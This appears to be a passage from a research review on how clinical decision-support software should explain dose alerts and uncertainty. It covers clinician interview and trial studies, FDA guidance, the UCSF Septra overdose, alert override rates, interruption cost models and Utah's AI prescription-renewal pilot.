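Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three factors that contributed most to each prediction. Because the study is about deterioration alerts, it is useful here mainly as evidence of what busy clinicians want from any alert.

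Ten of the 14 wanted explanations they could act on. They preferred trends in breathing or blood pressure to facts such as length of stay, which they already knew was a risk and could do little about. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and five wanted to understand them at a glance. Nine asked for context, such as the patient's history. The requests for brevity and context conflict, and Rahman and colleagues recommend a short explanation with further detail on demand.

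The amoxicillin message mostly fits, since it has one action and its numbers are short enough to read at a glance. The guideline's text, the growth chart and the log can go behind a link. I would be wary of making the reason optional, because a pharmacist who sees only "dose not verified" has just the generic warning.

Six of the 14 participants trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. In one scenario the two explanation methods disagreed, and none of the second method's factors matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm. Most participants were untroubled, because the alert was right and they would examine the patient anyway. That tolerance doesn't apply to dose messages, because a wrong reason there leads the clinician to weigh the patient instead of making a phone call. Both scenarios used correct predictions, so the interviews can't show how clinicians treat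 a plausible explanation of a false alarm.

One senior doctor was happy for such a tool to list the patients he should see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use." A message reporting that the system could not verify a dose requires less trust than one recommending a dose, though he might object to both.

### Uncertainty for answers, steps and words

A message can attach doubt to the whole result or to parts of it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how much detail helps. They recruited 192 members of the American public online, all with a degree, experience with language models and no medical occupation. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with a prepared AI answer to help with each one. Four of the AI answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the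 web before deciding.

There were four groups of 48. The first saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with a red background behind words to which the model had given a low probability.

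| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

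Marking words raised the odds of agreement to 1.62 times those in the group that saw no uncertainty. Participants agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 51.7% to 57.3% according to the paper's text, but from 47.2% to 58.3% according to its table. The gain from accepting more right answers roughly offset the loss from accepting more wrong ones, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

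The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. The odds ratio was 0.42 for clicking a link and 0.81 for searching the web. The second ratio is closer to 1 than expected from the percentages, and the paper gives inconsistent link-click rates for this group, so the size of the effect needs checking, though its direction is consistent. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for the whole-answer score.

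Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. Twelve people in the diagram group did not verify the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. One explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

This is a concern for the amoxicillin message, which is also tidy and itemised. A pharmacist could read its five clear lines, feel that somebody has dealt with the matter, and release the order. The last line is meant to guard against this by directing her to look outside the software for a fact it doesn't have. The displays in the experiment showed how doubtful each part was, but not what was missing or who could supply it.

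The experiment also changed several things at once. The bar, the diagram and the red words differed in appearance and in the method used to estimate uncertainty, and the diagram also rearranged the answer into arguments. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. But the diagram's effect could come from seeing the arguments set out rather than from the percentages on them. The researchers also left the model's scores uncalibrated.

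Pharmacists might behave differently from the participants, since they know the subject and have a professional duty to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right, which is what guessing would achieve. A pharmacist who calls the prescriber and asks "What is it for?" is in a better position, because she doesn't have to judge a medical website.

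In the experiment's word-level display, red marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The number "88.9" should worry the clinician, but it is certain because it is the result of a division, so shading it red would be misleading.

### Hedging

Older research has examined phrases such as "I'm not sure". According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* that a first-person hedge reduced people's reliance on a language model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal hedge, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

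Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* turns the result into a design pattern, with sample openings such as "I am not entirely certain that…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with the system's users. Villavicencio and colleagues took their measures from the same experiment. In their study, showing a percentage for the whole answer barely changed agreement, so a percentage may not have the same effect as a hedge in words, although the two studies used different displays.

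Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is weak evidence of a real difference. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap would be four judgements.

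A hedge makes sense when a system gives an answer that might be wrong. "I'm not sure, but the dose seems appropriate" is better than the same sentence without the hedge, but it still gives the pharmacist no reason for the answer. The amoxicillin message has no answer to hedge. It reports that the dose is above the label's range and that the field is empty. Both facts are certain, and wording such as "88.9 may possibly exceed 45" would only make them look doubtful.

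The message is impersonal, however, and impersonal hedges did worse than first-person ones. Nobody knows whether this is also true of a plain statement such as "dose not verified", but a designer could test it against "I could not verify this dose". The first person also has a drawback when software fills in a template from a log, because it encourages the reader to imagine a colleague who has thought about the child.

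### A number beside the reason

The message could also include the 62%, since some clinicians ask for such numbers. Six of the 14 people whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, and one doctor wanted "shades of confidence" with intervals. A number can also distinguish a near coin-flip from a mild doubt, when "the model is uncertain" could describe either, and a pharmacist with 30 flagged orders might reasonably want to see the worst ones first. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which showing an AI's confidence helped people trust it more when that trust was warranted. Trials with doctors and pharmacists are a better test of that claim than interviews.

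The first argument against including a confidence score is that it doesn't change the next step. The score for the amoxicillin order is 62%, but the pharmacist would have to find out the indication even if it were 90%. The higher score would only tempt her to skip the call. If the message explains that specific information is missing, adding a score can therefore undermine that explanation.

For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues interviewed five clinicians at a children's hospital about sketches of a display for a model that predicts cardiac arrest within the next ten minutes. All five said they would go back to the patient if the risk rose, however uncertain the score was. They also wanted to know which raw data had changed the risk and the uncertainty, and four gave less weight to a model when they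 knew of a problem with the data, such as a lead that had fallen off. Harrigan and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on seeing the sources of uncertainty than on its degree, and that calibration alone isn't enough. The sample is very small, but the clinicians' reasoning is close to the pharmacist's.

Readers can also misunderstand displays of uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 ward managers and nurses used forecasts of staffing needs, some with a shaded band that widened as the forecast became less certain. They were good at finding the days that required action, with F1 scores of at least 0.94. But when asked which days had the least certain forecast of staff absences, they scored 0.31 with the basic band, even though an information button explained it. Their average confidence in their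 decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the band appeared, though lower confidence might be appropriate if the forecast is poor. A band on a chart is harder to read than a percentage, so this is only indirect evidence against the 62%.

In the same study, Rollwagen and colleagues also found a risk in relying on reasons alone. They gave participants six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without a short explanation for each. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. But eye-tracking glasses showed that with explanations, participants spent more of their viewing time on the advice (23.8%, up from 18.7%) and less on the plan (65.3%, down from 73.2%). A dose message should therefore appear beside the order, where the pharmacist can compare them, and never cover it.

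On balance, the message should leave out the score whenever the software can identify a specific gap. The score can still help sort the queue, and a calibrated version can go in the detail view, labeled with what it measures. The numbers in the message should be facts about the order: the dose, the range, the patient's weight and how old that measurement is.

Inconsistent readings are an exception because the disagreement is all the software has found. "Three of five readings gave 800 mg per dose" is better than "60% confidence" because the reader can see what was counted and what the alternative was. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an earlier skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which people adjusted their reliance better when uncertainty was shown as a frequency.

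### Independent review under US rules

In the United States, the contents of the message can affect whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient. Software that fails this criterion isn't illegal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

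The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document. It is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list what the agency recommends:

- The software or its labelling should state the intended use and the intended user.
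- The software or its labelling should identify the medical information it needs as input.
- The software or its labelling should describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used.
- The output should give relevant information about the patient and "other knowns/unknowns for consideration".

Only the last item has to appear in the output, so the pharmacist needn't read about training data each time she checks a dose. The full text of FDA (2026) gives missing, corrupted or unexpected input values as examples of the unknowns. The empty indication field is a missing value, and the 14-month-old weight is arguably an unexpected one. The agency also wants sources to be identified, for instance by a guideline's date or version, and the information most relevant to the decision to come first, with more detail available. The message that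 lists eight possible causes would do a poor job of putting the most relevant information first.

A score alone would be worse. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because it gives the clinician no information about the key variables behind the recommendation. An acceptable example for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the guideline and whether any expected input was missing.

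The third criterion restricts what the message can recommend. Software has to support a professional's judgement, and a specific treatment directive generally fails that test. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. "Reduce to 400 mg twice daily" would probably not qualify for this exception, because the right dose depends on an indication that nobody has entered. Asking for the indication is safer, both legally and clinically. It is less clear whether software that holds the order meets the criterion. The FDA's medication examples are mostly notifications and lists of options, and the agency considers the level of automation, so a developer whose software blocks orders should get advice on that feature.

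Faruq and Deoras explain the concern as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. Both errors are more likely under time pressure, so the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. An order for oral amoxicillin normally leaves time for a phone call, but an order for adrenaline during a child's cardiac arrest does not, even with a well-written five-line message.

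## Deciding when to interrupt, inform or hand over

Even a well-written message doesn't help if the clinician closes it unread. In July 2013, a hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, after its software had warned both the doctor and the pharmacist.

### The San Francisco overdose

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, documented the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* and in *The Overdose* (2015), a five-part series. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reprints the opening. The patient, Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one double-strength tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day.

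Two hospital rules complicated the order. One required doctors to order by body weight for patients under 40 kg, according to a passage of Wachter's text reproduced by Isegoria, and Garcia weighed 38.6 kg. The other applied when the calculated dose differed by more than 5% from the one the pharmacy could supply, so the pharmacist texted the doctor and asked her to reorder the drug in milligrams.

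She reopened the ordering screen and didn't notice that it was set to milligrams per kilogram. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient doctors use to state the dose. The error can be reconstructed from these figures:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or 38.6 tablets.

The nearest half tablet is 38½, the number the hospital dispensed. Confusing these two units always multiplies a dose by the patient's weight in kilograms, so the same mistake with the 18 kg child would have caused an 18-fold overdose.

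Published accounts of the overdose differ slightly. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement video *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter calls it a 39-fold overdose. EyeWorld gives 38.5 tablets but wrongly says the pharmacist entered the order. The World (2016) describes 39 shrink-wrapped pills, which would be consistent with 38 whole tablets and one half tablet.

The doctor received an alert that the order was an overdose. She was busy with other sick children, took it for another nuisance alert, and closed it. The pharmacist closed his too. A robot then packed the 38½ tablets as a single dose. Rough Type, which quotes Wachter on the robot, comments that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

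According to The World, the nurse thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, but decided against it. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that a barcode scan then confirmed the dose to her. Garcia took all the tablets. Just past midnight he complained of numbness and tingling, and he later had a seizure, but he survived.

### What a better reason could have changed

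The alerts were right about the most important fact, but they didn't lead either reader to the unit field. A message like the one for the amoxicillin order might have done so:

> I have not verified the dose of Septra, and the order is on hold. At 160 mg per kg, each dose is 38½ tablets. The order that this order replaces was for about one tablet. You can settle this by checking the unit and entering the number of tablets per dose.

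"38½ tablets" is hard to mistake for a rounding problem. Comparing the new order with the old one would also have been useful, because the doctor had meant to change only how she expressed the dose. Still, this is a guess about how two busy people would have reacted, and it assumes they would have read the message.

Wachter reports that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. If the pharmacists spent ten seconds on each of theirs, they would spend about 444 working hours a month on alerts.

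Other failures had nothing to do with the wording. The two rules forced a second order for a dose that everybody agreed on. The barcode scanner only checked the tablets against the order, so it could not catch the doctor's mistake in the order itself. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) also points to a hospital culture that discouraged questions.

A passage quoted by Slackfeed (2015) explains that UCSF had also decided against maximum dose limits, which would have greyed out doses several times above the published maximum. A teaching hospital that treats rare diseases has some reason to avoid such limits, since some of its patients can need unusual doses. But 38½ tablets is so far above any normal dose that even a very generous limit would have caught it.

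### How often clinicians override alerts

An override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, collected override rates and reviewers' judgements of whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest figures for four kinds of alert.

| Alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
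|---|---|---|
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |

Wong and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. The high override rate therefore mainly reflects poor alerts. But if the reviewers' judgements held for all the alerts, every 1,000 would include about 104 inappropriate overrides. Clinicians would have followed only 70 alerts, so they would have dismissed more useful warnings than they acted on.

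Alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys can perform much worse. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts over three years. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. For drug interactions, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classed 158 of 496 overrides in primary care as inappropriate, which is 31.9%, although the paper describes it as over a third.

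These rates also depend on what counts as an override. A prescriber can cancel an order when the alert appears and enter the same one an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts an identical order within 48 hours as an override, whereas an earlier study by the same researchers checked only whether the order changed at the time of the alert. A hospital that uses the earlier definition will record some alerts as successful even though the prescriber later entered the same order.

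Low-value alerts make useful ones less effective because people learn to expect that an alert won't matter. If 95 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who closes them all unread will be right 95 times and save a few seconds each time. She won't find out that the other five mattered unless a patient is harmed and somebody tells her. When a serious alert appears in the same kind of box, she has little reason to treat it differently.

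The kidney study is consistent with this. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who triggered fewer. This doesn't prove that the alerts caused the difference, because prescribers who see many patients with kidney disease will trigger more alerts and may also know better when a dose is safe.

### Learning the usual dose from past orders

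One way to reduce the number of alerts is to learn what prescribers normally order and flag only the exceptions. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes how this works. The software uses past orders to build a model of how likely each dose is for a particular kind of patient. It then raises an alert if

P(dose | patient, drug) < ε,

where ε is a very small probability that the designers choose.

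Suppose a hospital has 2,000 past amoxicillin orders for children of 15 to 20 kg, and eight of them were for 800 mg twice daily. The probability of that dose is 0.4%, so a system with ε set at 1% would flag our order. But suppose only 20 of the 2,000 orders recorded an ear infection, and six of those were for 800 mg. If the prescriber had entered that indication, the probability would be 30% and no alert would appear.

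The choice of inputs matters just as much. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticises a method called DDC that considered only the dose and how often the patient takes it. Such a method might never flag 800 mg twice daily, because that dose is ordinary for a teenager.

MedAware, a commercial system from Israel, is the most studied product of this type. In one hospital study by Segal and colleagues, it checked 78,017 prescriptions and produced 282 alerts (0.4%). Clinicians stopped or changed 135 prescriptions, or 48% of the alerts, although *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* gives MedAware's rate as 43%.

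Schiff and colleagues found that about three-quarters of MedAware's alerts were valid according to patients' charts, and that 75% of the valid ones were clinically useful, which implies that about 56% of all the alerts were useful. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a study of 10,668 MedAware alerts at two Boston medical centres. The existing software would have missed 68.2% of them. In a random sample, 92% of the alerts were accurate according to the structured data in the record, but only 79.7% were clinically valid, so some evidently described the recorded data correctly but were wrong about the patient.

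The same article reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure could be a total or a rate per alert. If it is a rate, which seems more likely, MedAware led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total. That could still be an improvement if most of the lost changes were trivial, but a hospital that switched off its old alerts would need to know what they had been catching.

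None of these figures is specific to doses, since MedAware also looks for overlapping drugs and for drugs that don't match the diagnosis. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* notes that Segal and colleagues didn't disclose how the learning works, probably for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot easily test whether the reason the system gives for an alert is what actually triggered it. A hospital should also find out who paid for each study before relying on its results.

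*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested another system, MedGuard, whose alerts are closer to the kind needed for the amoxicillin order. MedGuard compares drugs with diagnoses and can prompt the prescriber to add a missing diagnosis. It flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and prescribers accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. Each accepted recommendation led to a new diagnosis on the record or a changed prescription.

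That is a high acceptance rate for medication alerts, and it suggests that prescribers will answer a specific request. But the study had no comparison group, and accepting a suggested diagnosis is easier than rethinking a dose. Also, when the system inferred the diagnosis from the drug, a prescriber's click to accept it doesn't independently confirm it.

### A rule for interrupting

An interruption takes time and attention from other patients, so it should be worth more than it costs. A simple rule is to interrupt if

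p × H > C,

where *p* is the chance that the order is wrong, *H* is the harm that the interruption would avoid if it is, and *C* is the cost of the interruption. All three values in the examples below are invented, and *H* and *C* use the same arbitrary points.

Suppose an order has a 3% chance of being wrong, the avoidable harm (H) is 200, and the burden of interrupting (C) is 2. The expected benefit of interrupting is 0.03 × 200 = 6, which is greater than 2, so the system should interrupt. If the chance of error is only 0.5%, the expected benefit is 0.005 × 200 = 1, and a passive note is enough. The break-even chance of error is C/H = 2/200, or 1%.

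This calculation needs a calibrated probability, so a confidence score can be useful inside the software even if it does little for the pharmacist who reads it. The hospital could estimate *p* for each kind of alert by tracking what happened to the orders. AHRQ PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) summarises a study that found antibiotic overdoses by combining prescribing alerts with records of the medicines patients received.

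*H* covers only the harm that the interruption would prevent, which depends on whether readers act on it. Suppose the full harm is 400 and half of the readers would correct the error, which gives the 200 above. If frequent trivial alerts reduce that to one reader in ten, the avoidable harm falls to 40. At a 3% chance of error, the benefit of interrupting is then 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is below *C*, so the alert is no longer worth showing even though the order is as dangerous as before. A designer should therefore include the damage to later alerts in *C*, even though it is hard to measure.

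The reason for uncertainty can change the result in two ways. First, it affects the burden of an interruption. A generic warning might have a burden of 2 because the reader has to repeat the whole check, while "What is the amoxicillin for?" might have a burden of 0.5 because the prescriber already knows the answer. With that question, even the order with a 0.5% chance of error justifies an interruption, since 1 is more than 0.5.

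The prescriber can answer a question about the dose in seconds while still filling in the form. An hour later, the pharmacy has to phone the prescriber, and the family may have to wait.

Second, whom the system should interrupt depends on why it can't verify the dose. If two references disagree, interrupting the prescriber would avoid almost no harm, however likely the dose is to be wrong, because she can't settle the question. That message should go to the senior pharmacist.

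For the amoxicillin order, suppose there is a 38% chance that the dose is wrong and the avoidable harm is 20. The benefit is 0.38 × 20 = 7.6, so the system should interrupt. Once the prescriber enters "acute otitis media", the remaining doubt is whether the child has grown enough to make the dose slightly low. Even if the chance of that is 50%, the avoidable harm is only 1, so the benefit is 0.5. The system should release the order and leave a passive note to weigh the child.

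### From a passive note to a hard stop

Designers have more than two choices. The table compares five, using the amoxicillin order and variations on it.

| Response | What it requires | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive note | Nothing | An ear infection dose that may be slightly low because the weight is old | Nobody reads it |
| Interruption | Closing a message | A dose somewhat above the range for a recorded indication | Clinicians close it by habit |
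| Required answer | Entering a particular fact | The empty indication field | People enter anything that clears the box |
| Hard stop | Changing the order, or getting another person's approval | 3,000 mg twice daily for the 18 kg child | It delays a correct dose |
| Deferral | A decision by someone else | Two references that disagree | The case waits in a queue |

A warning that gives a good reason can still fail if it is too easy to dismiss. *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a patient who received conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, at more than three times its maximum dose. The dose would have been appropriate for one of the drug's lipid-based forms. A warning had specifically asked the prescriber to verify that the dose did not exceed 1.5 mg per kg, but it disappeared when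 the prescriber pressed Enter. The patient had a cardiac arrest within three hours of the dose and died.

An alert that requires an answer is harder to ignore, although the answer may be useless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason prescribers selected for overriding an interaction alert was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. They chose "other" for 19.7% and wrote an explanation for only 3.6%. The software can't check a promise to monitor, but it can use an indication to look up the right dose range. The system should therefore ask for a fact it can use, not why the prescriber disagrees.

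A hard stop has an additional cost, because it also holds up orders that are correct. The rule becomes

p × H > C + (1 − p) × D,

where *D* is the harm of delaying a correct order. With a 3% chance of error, an avoidable harm of 200, a cost of 2 and a delay harm of 10, the benefit is 6 and the total cost is 11.7. An ordinary interruption is justified, but a hard stop isn't. If the chance of error is 95%, the benefit rises to 190 and the cost falls to 2.5, so the system should stop the order.

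Hard stops suit doses that are almost certainly wrong. A limit of ten times the usual dose would have blocked the 38½ tablets of Septra and let through an amoxicillin order at double the label's maximum. But the same limit would have let through the fatal amphotericin dose, so limits have to be specific to each drug and formulation. The software also needs a way for clinicians to give an unusual dose immediately in an emergency.

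Having no dose limit is risky even with experienced staff. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) recounts a near-miss in which a doctor read "U-100", the strength of an insulin product, as a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy system had no dose limits for insulin and didn't prompt the pharmacist to look again.

### Deferral in Utah's renewal pilot

Deferral means that a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. It matters most when the software would otherwise act alone, as in Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't renew controlled substances, and it never has to propose a dose because it can't start a new drug or change an existing dose.

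Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It asks about the indication, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests before deciding whether to renew the prescription.

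The agreement discloses one precise trigger for a handover. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. The other automatic triggers are much vaguer. They cover conflicting information, signs of possible complications from the drug, and clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds" that the agreement doesn't specify. Medical Economics (2026) adds that the system must escalate concerning symptoms and potential drug interactions, which is more concrete but doesn't establish how severe a symptom has to be.

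Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Every renewal reaches the pharmacist marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. If the system can't read the prescription or match the name, it tells the patient it can't help and gives a technical support email address, but it doesn't hand the case to anyone. A patient with a smudged label could be left without her medicine, though she could still go to her usual doctor.

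Human review is due to shrink in three phases. Under the agreement, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample for the second phase. The second discrepancy matters because a 10% sample would leave most of the first unsupervised renewals unchecked.

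In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites complications and the need for new laboratory work among the reasons for escalation. The next table converts the percentages into cases per 100 requests.

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
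|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 65.5 | 6.5, wanted more information |
| Escalated (28) | 19.3 | 8.7, thought it overly cautious |

The first physician judged that 25.8% of cases needed more than a routine renewal, and the system failed to escalate about a quarter of those (6.5% of all cases). This may overstate the system's failures, because when the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the request. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, but using a second opinion this way could not have lowered the figure.

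The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from March, criticised the lack of a planned independent evaluation. The state has since started one, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board. The slides also report that the state removed one drug from the list and strengthened its requirements on health records.

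Access to records matters because a photograph and a patient's answers don't include everything in the patient's medical record. A patient may know that she takes a tablet for her blood pressure but not that her last kidney test was abnormal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's record.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension in April, arguing, as TechTarget reports, that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements between the system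 and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The system was under full supervision, so these results can't show how well its own escalations would protect patients without that supervision.

Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in light of the overly cautious cases. The state says it isn't in a hurry. Loosening one general threshold could remove some of the 8.7 unnecessary escalations but also some of the 19.3 necessary ones. Grouping the escalations by reason first would be safer. If physicians nearly always dismissed one trigger and nearly always agreed with another, Doctronic could relax only the first.

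The agreement would allow this, since it requires Doctronic to log every decision point. But the monthly reports it specifies cover the numbers of accepted and denied requests and how often physicians agreed, with no breakdown by reason. The agreement also doesn't require the system to tell the physician why it escalated a case. A physician who is told only that a case was "escalated" has to repeat the assessment. With a message such as "The newest prescription is for 10 mg and the photographed label shows 20 mg", the physician can start by finding out which dose the patient should be taking.

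## What clinicians do when shown scores or reasons

A message can correctly identify the missing information and reach the right clinician, but still have no effect because the clinician doesn't believe it or has no time to act on it. Only trials with clinicians can show how they respond. The trial with the setting closest to the amoxicillin order used pharmacists, though they were checking which pills were in a bottle.

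### Pharmacists checking pills

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) gave 30 American pharmacists 200 mock checks each. For every check, the pharmacist compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference picture of the right drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. An AI system gave advice on 100 of the checks.

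The advice consisted of four boxes, one each for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four green boxes meant "accept" and anything else meant "reject". Half of the pharmacists, chosen at random, also saw a histogram. The model had estimated the probability that its identification was correct 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and the histogram showed how widely the estimates varied.

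The real system identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. Lester and colleagues chose pictures that lowered this to 79%, so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. The advice was right on 82 of the 100 checks, because in three of them the system misidentified a wrong pill but correctly rejected it.

The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. When they worked without the AI system, they had no advice by which to sort the results, so the column for that condition repeats one figure in the rows for wrong drugs and another in the rows for correct drugs.

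| What the AI system did | Checks per pharmacist | No AI | Boxes only | Boxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approved a correct drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Approved a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rejected a correct drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. When given such advice, pharmacists who saw the histogram decided correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% in the comparison group. But each group had only 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice. The histogram group therefore made 25 correct decisions out of 30 and the comparison group made 23, so two more mistakes in the histogram group would have eliminated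 the difference.

The evidence of a benefit is stronger where the system was right to reject the bottle. Each group made 330 of those decisions, and the histogram group got about 14 more right. But the histogram group also rejected more correctly filled bottles. Per 100 checks, pharmacists with the histogram let through about 1.2 wrong drugs and sent back 5.7 correct ones, compared with 2.3 and 3.5 with the boxes alone. So the histogram prevented one wrong drug for about every two extra needless rechecks, which most pharmacists would probably accept.

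They might not accept it in a real pharmacy, where errors are probably much rarer. In the experiment, 24% of the bottles held the wrong drug, while Lester and colleagues put dispensing errors at 1.5% of prescriptions. If only 1.5% of the bottles were wrong and the pharmacists behaved the same way, the histogram would cause more than 40 needless rechecks for each wrong drug it prevented.

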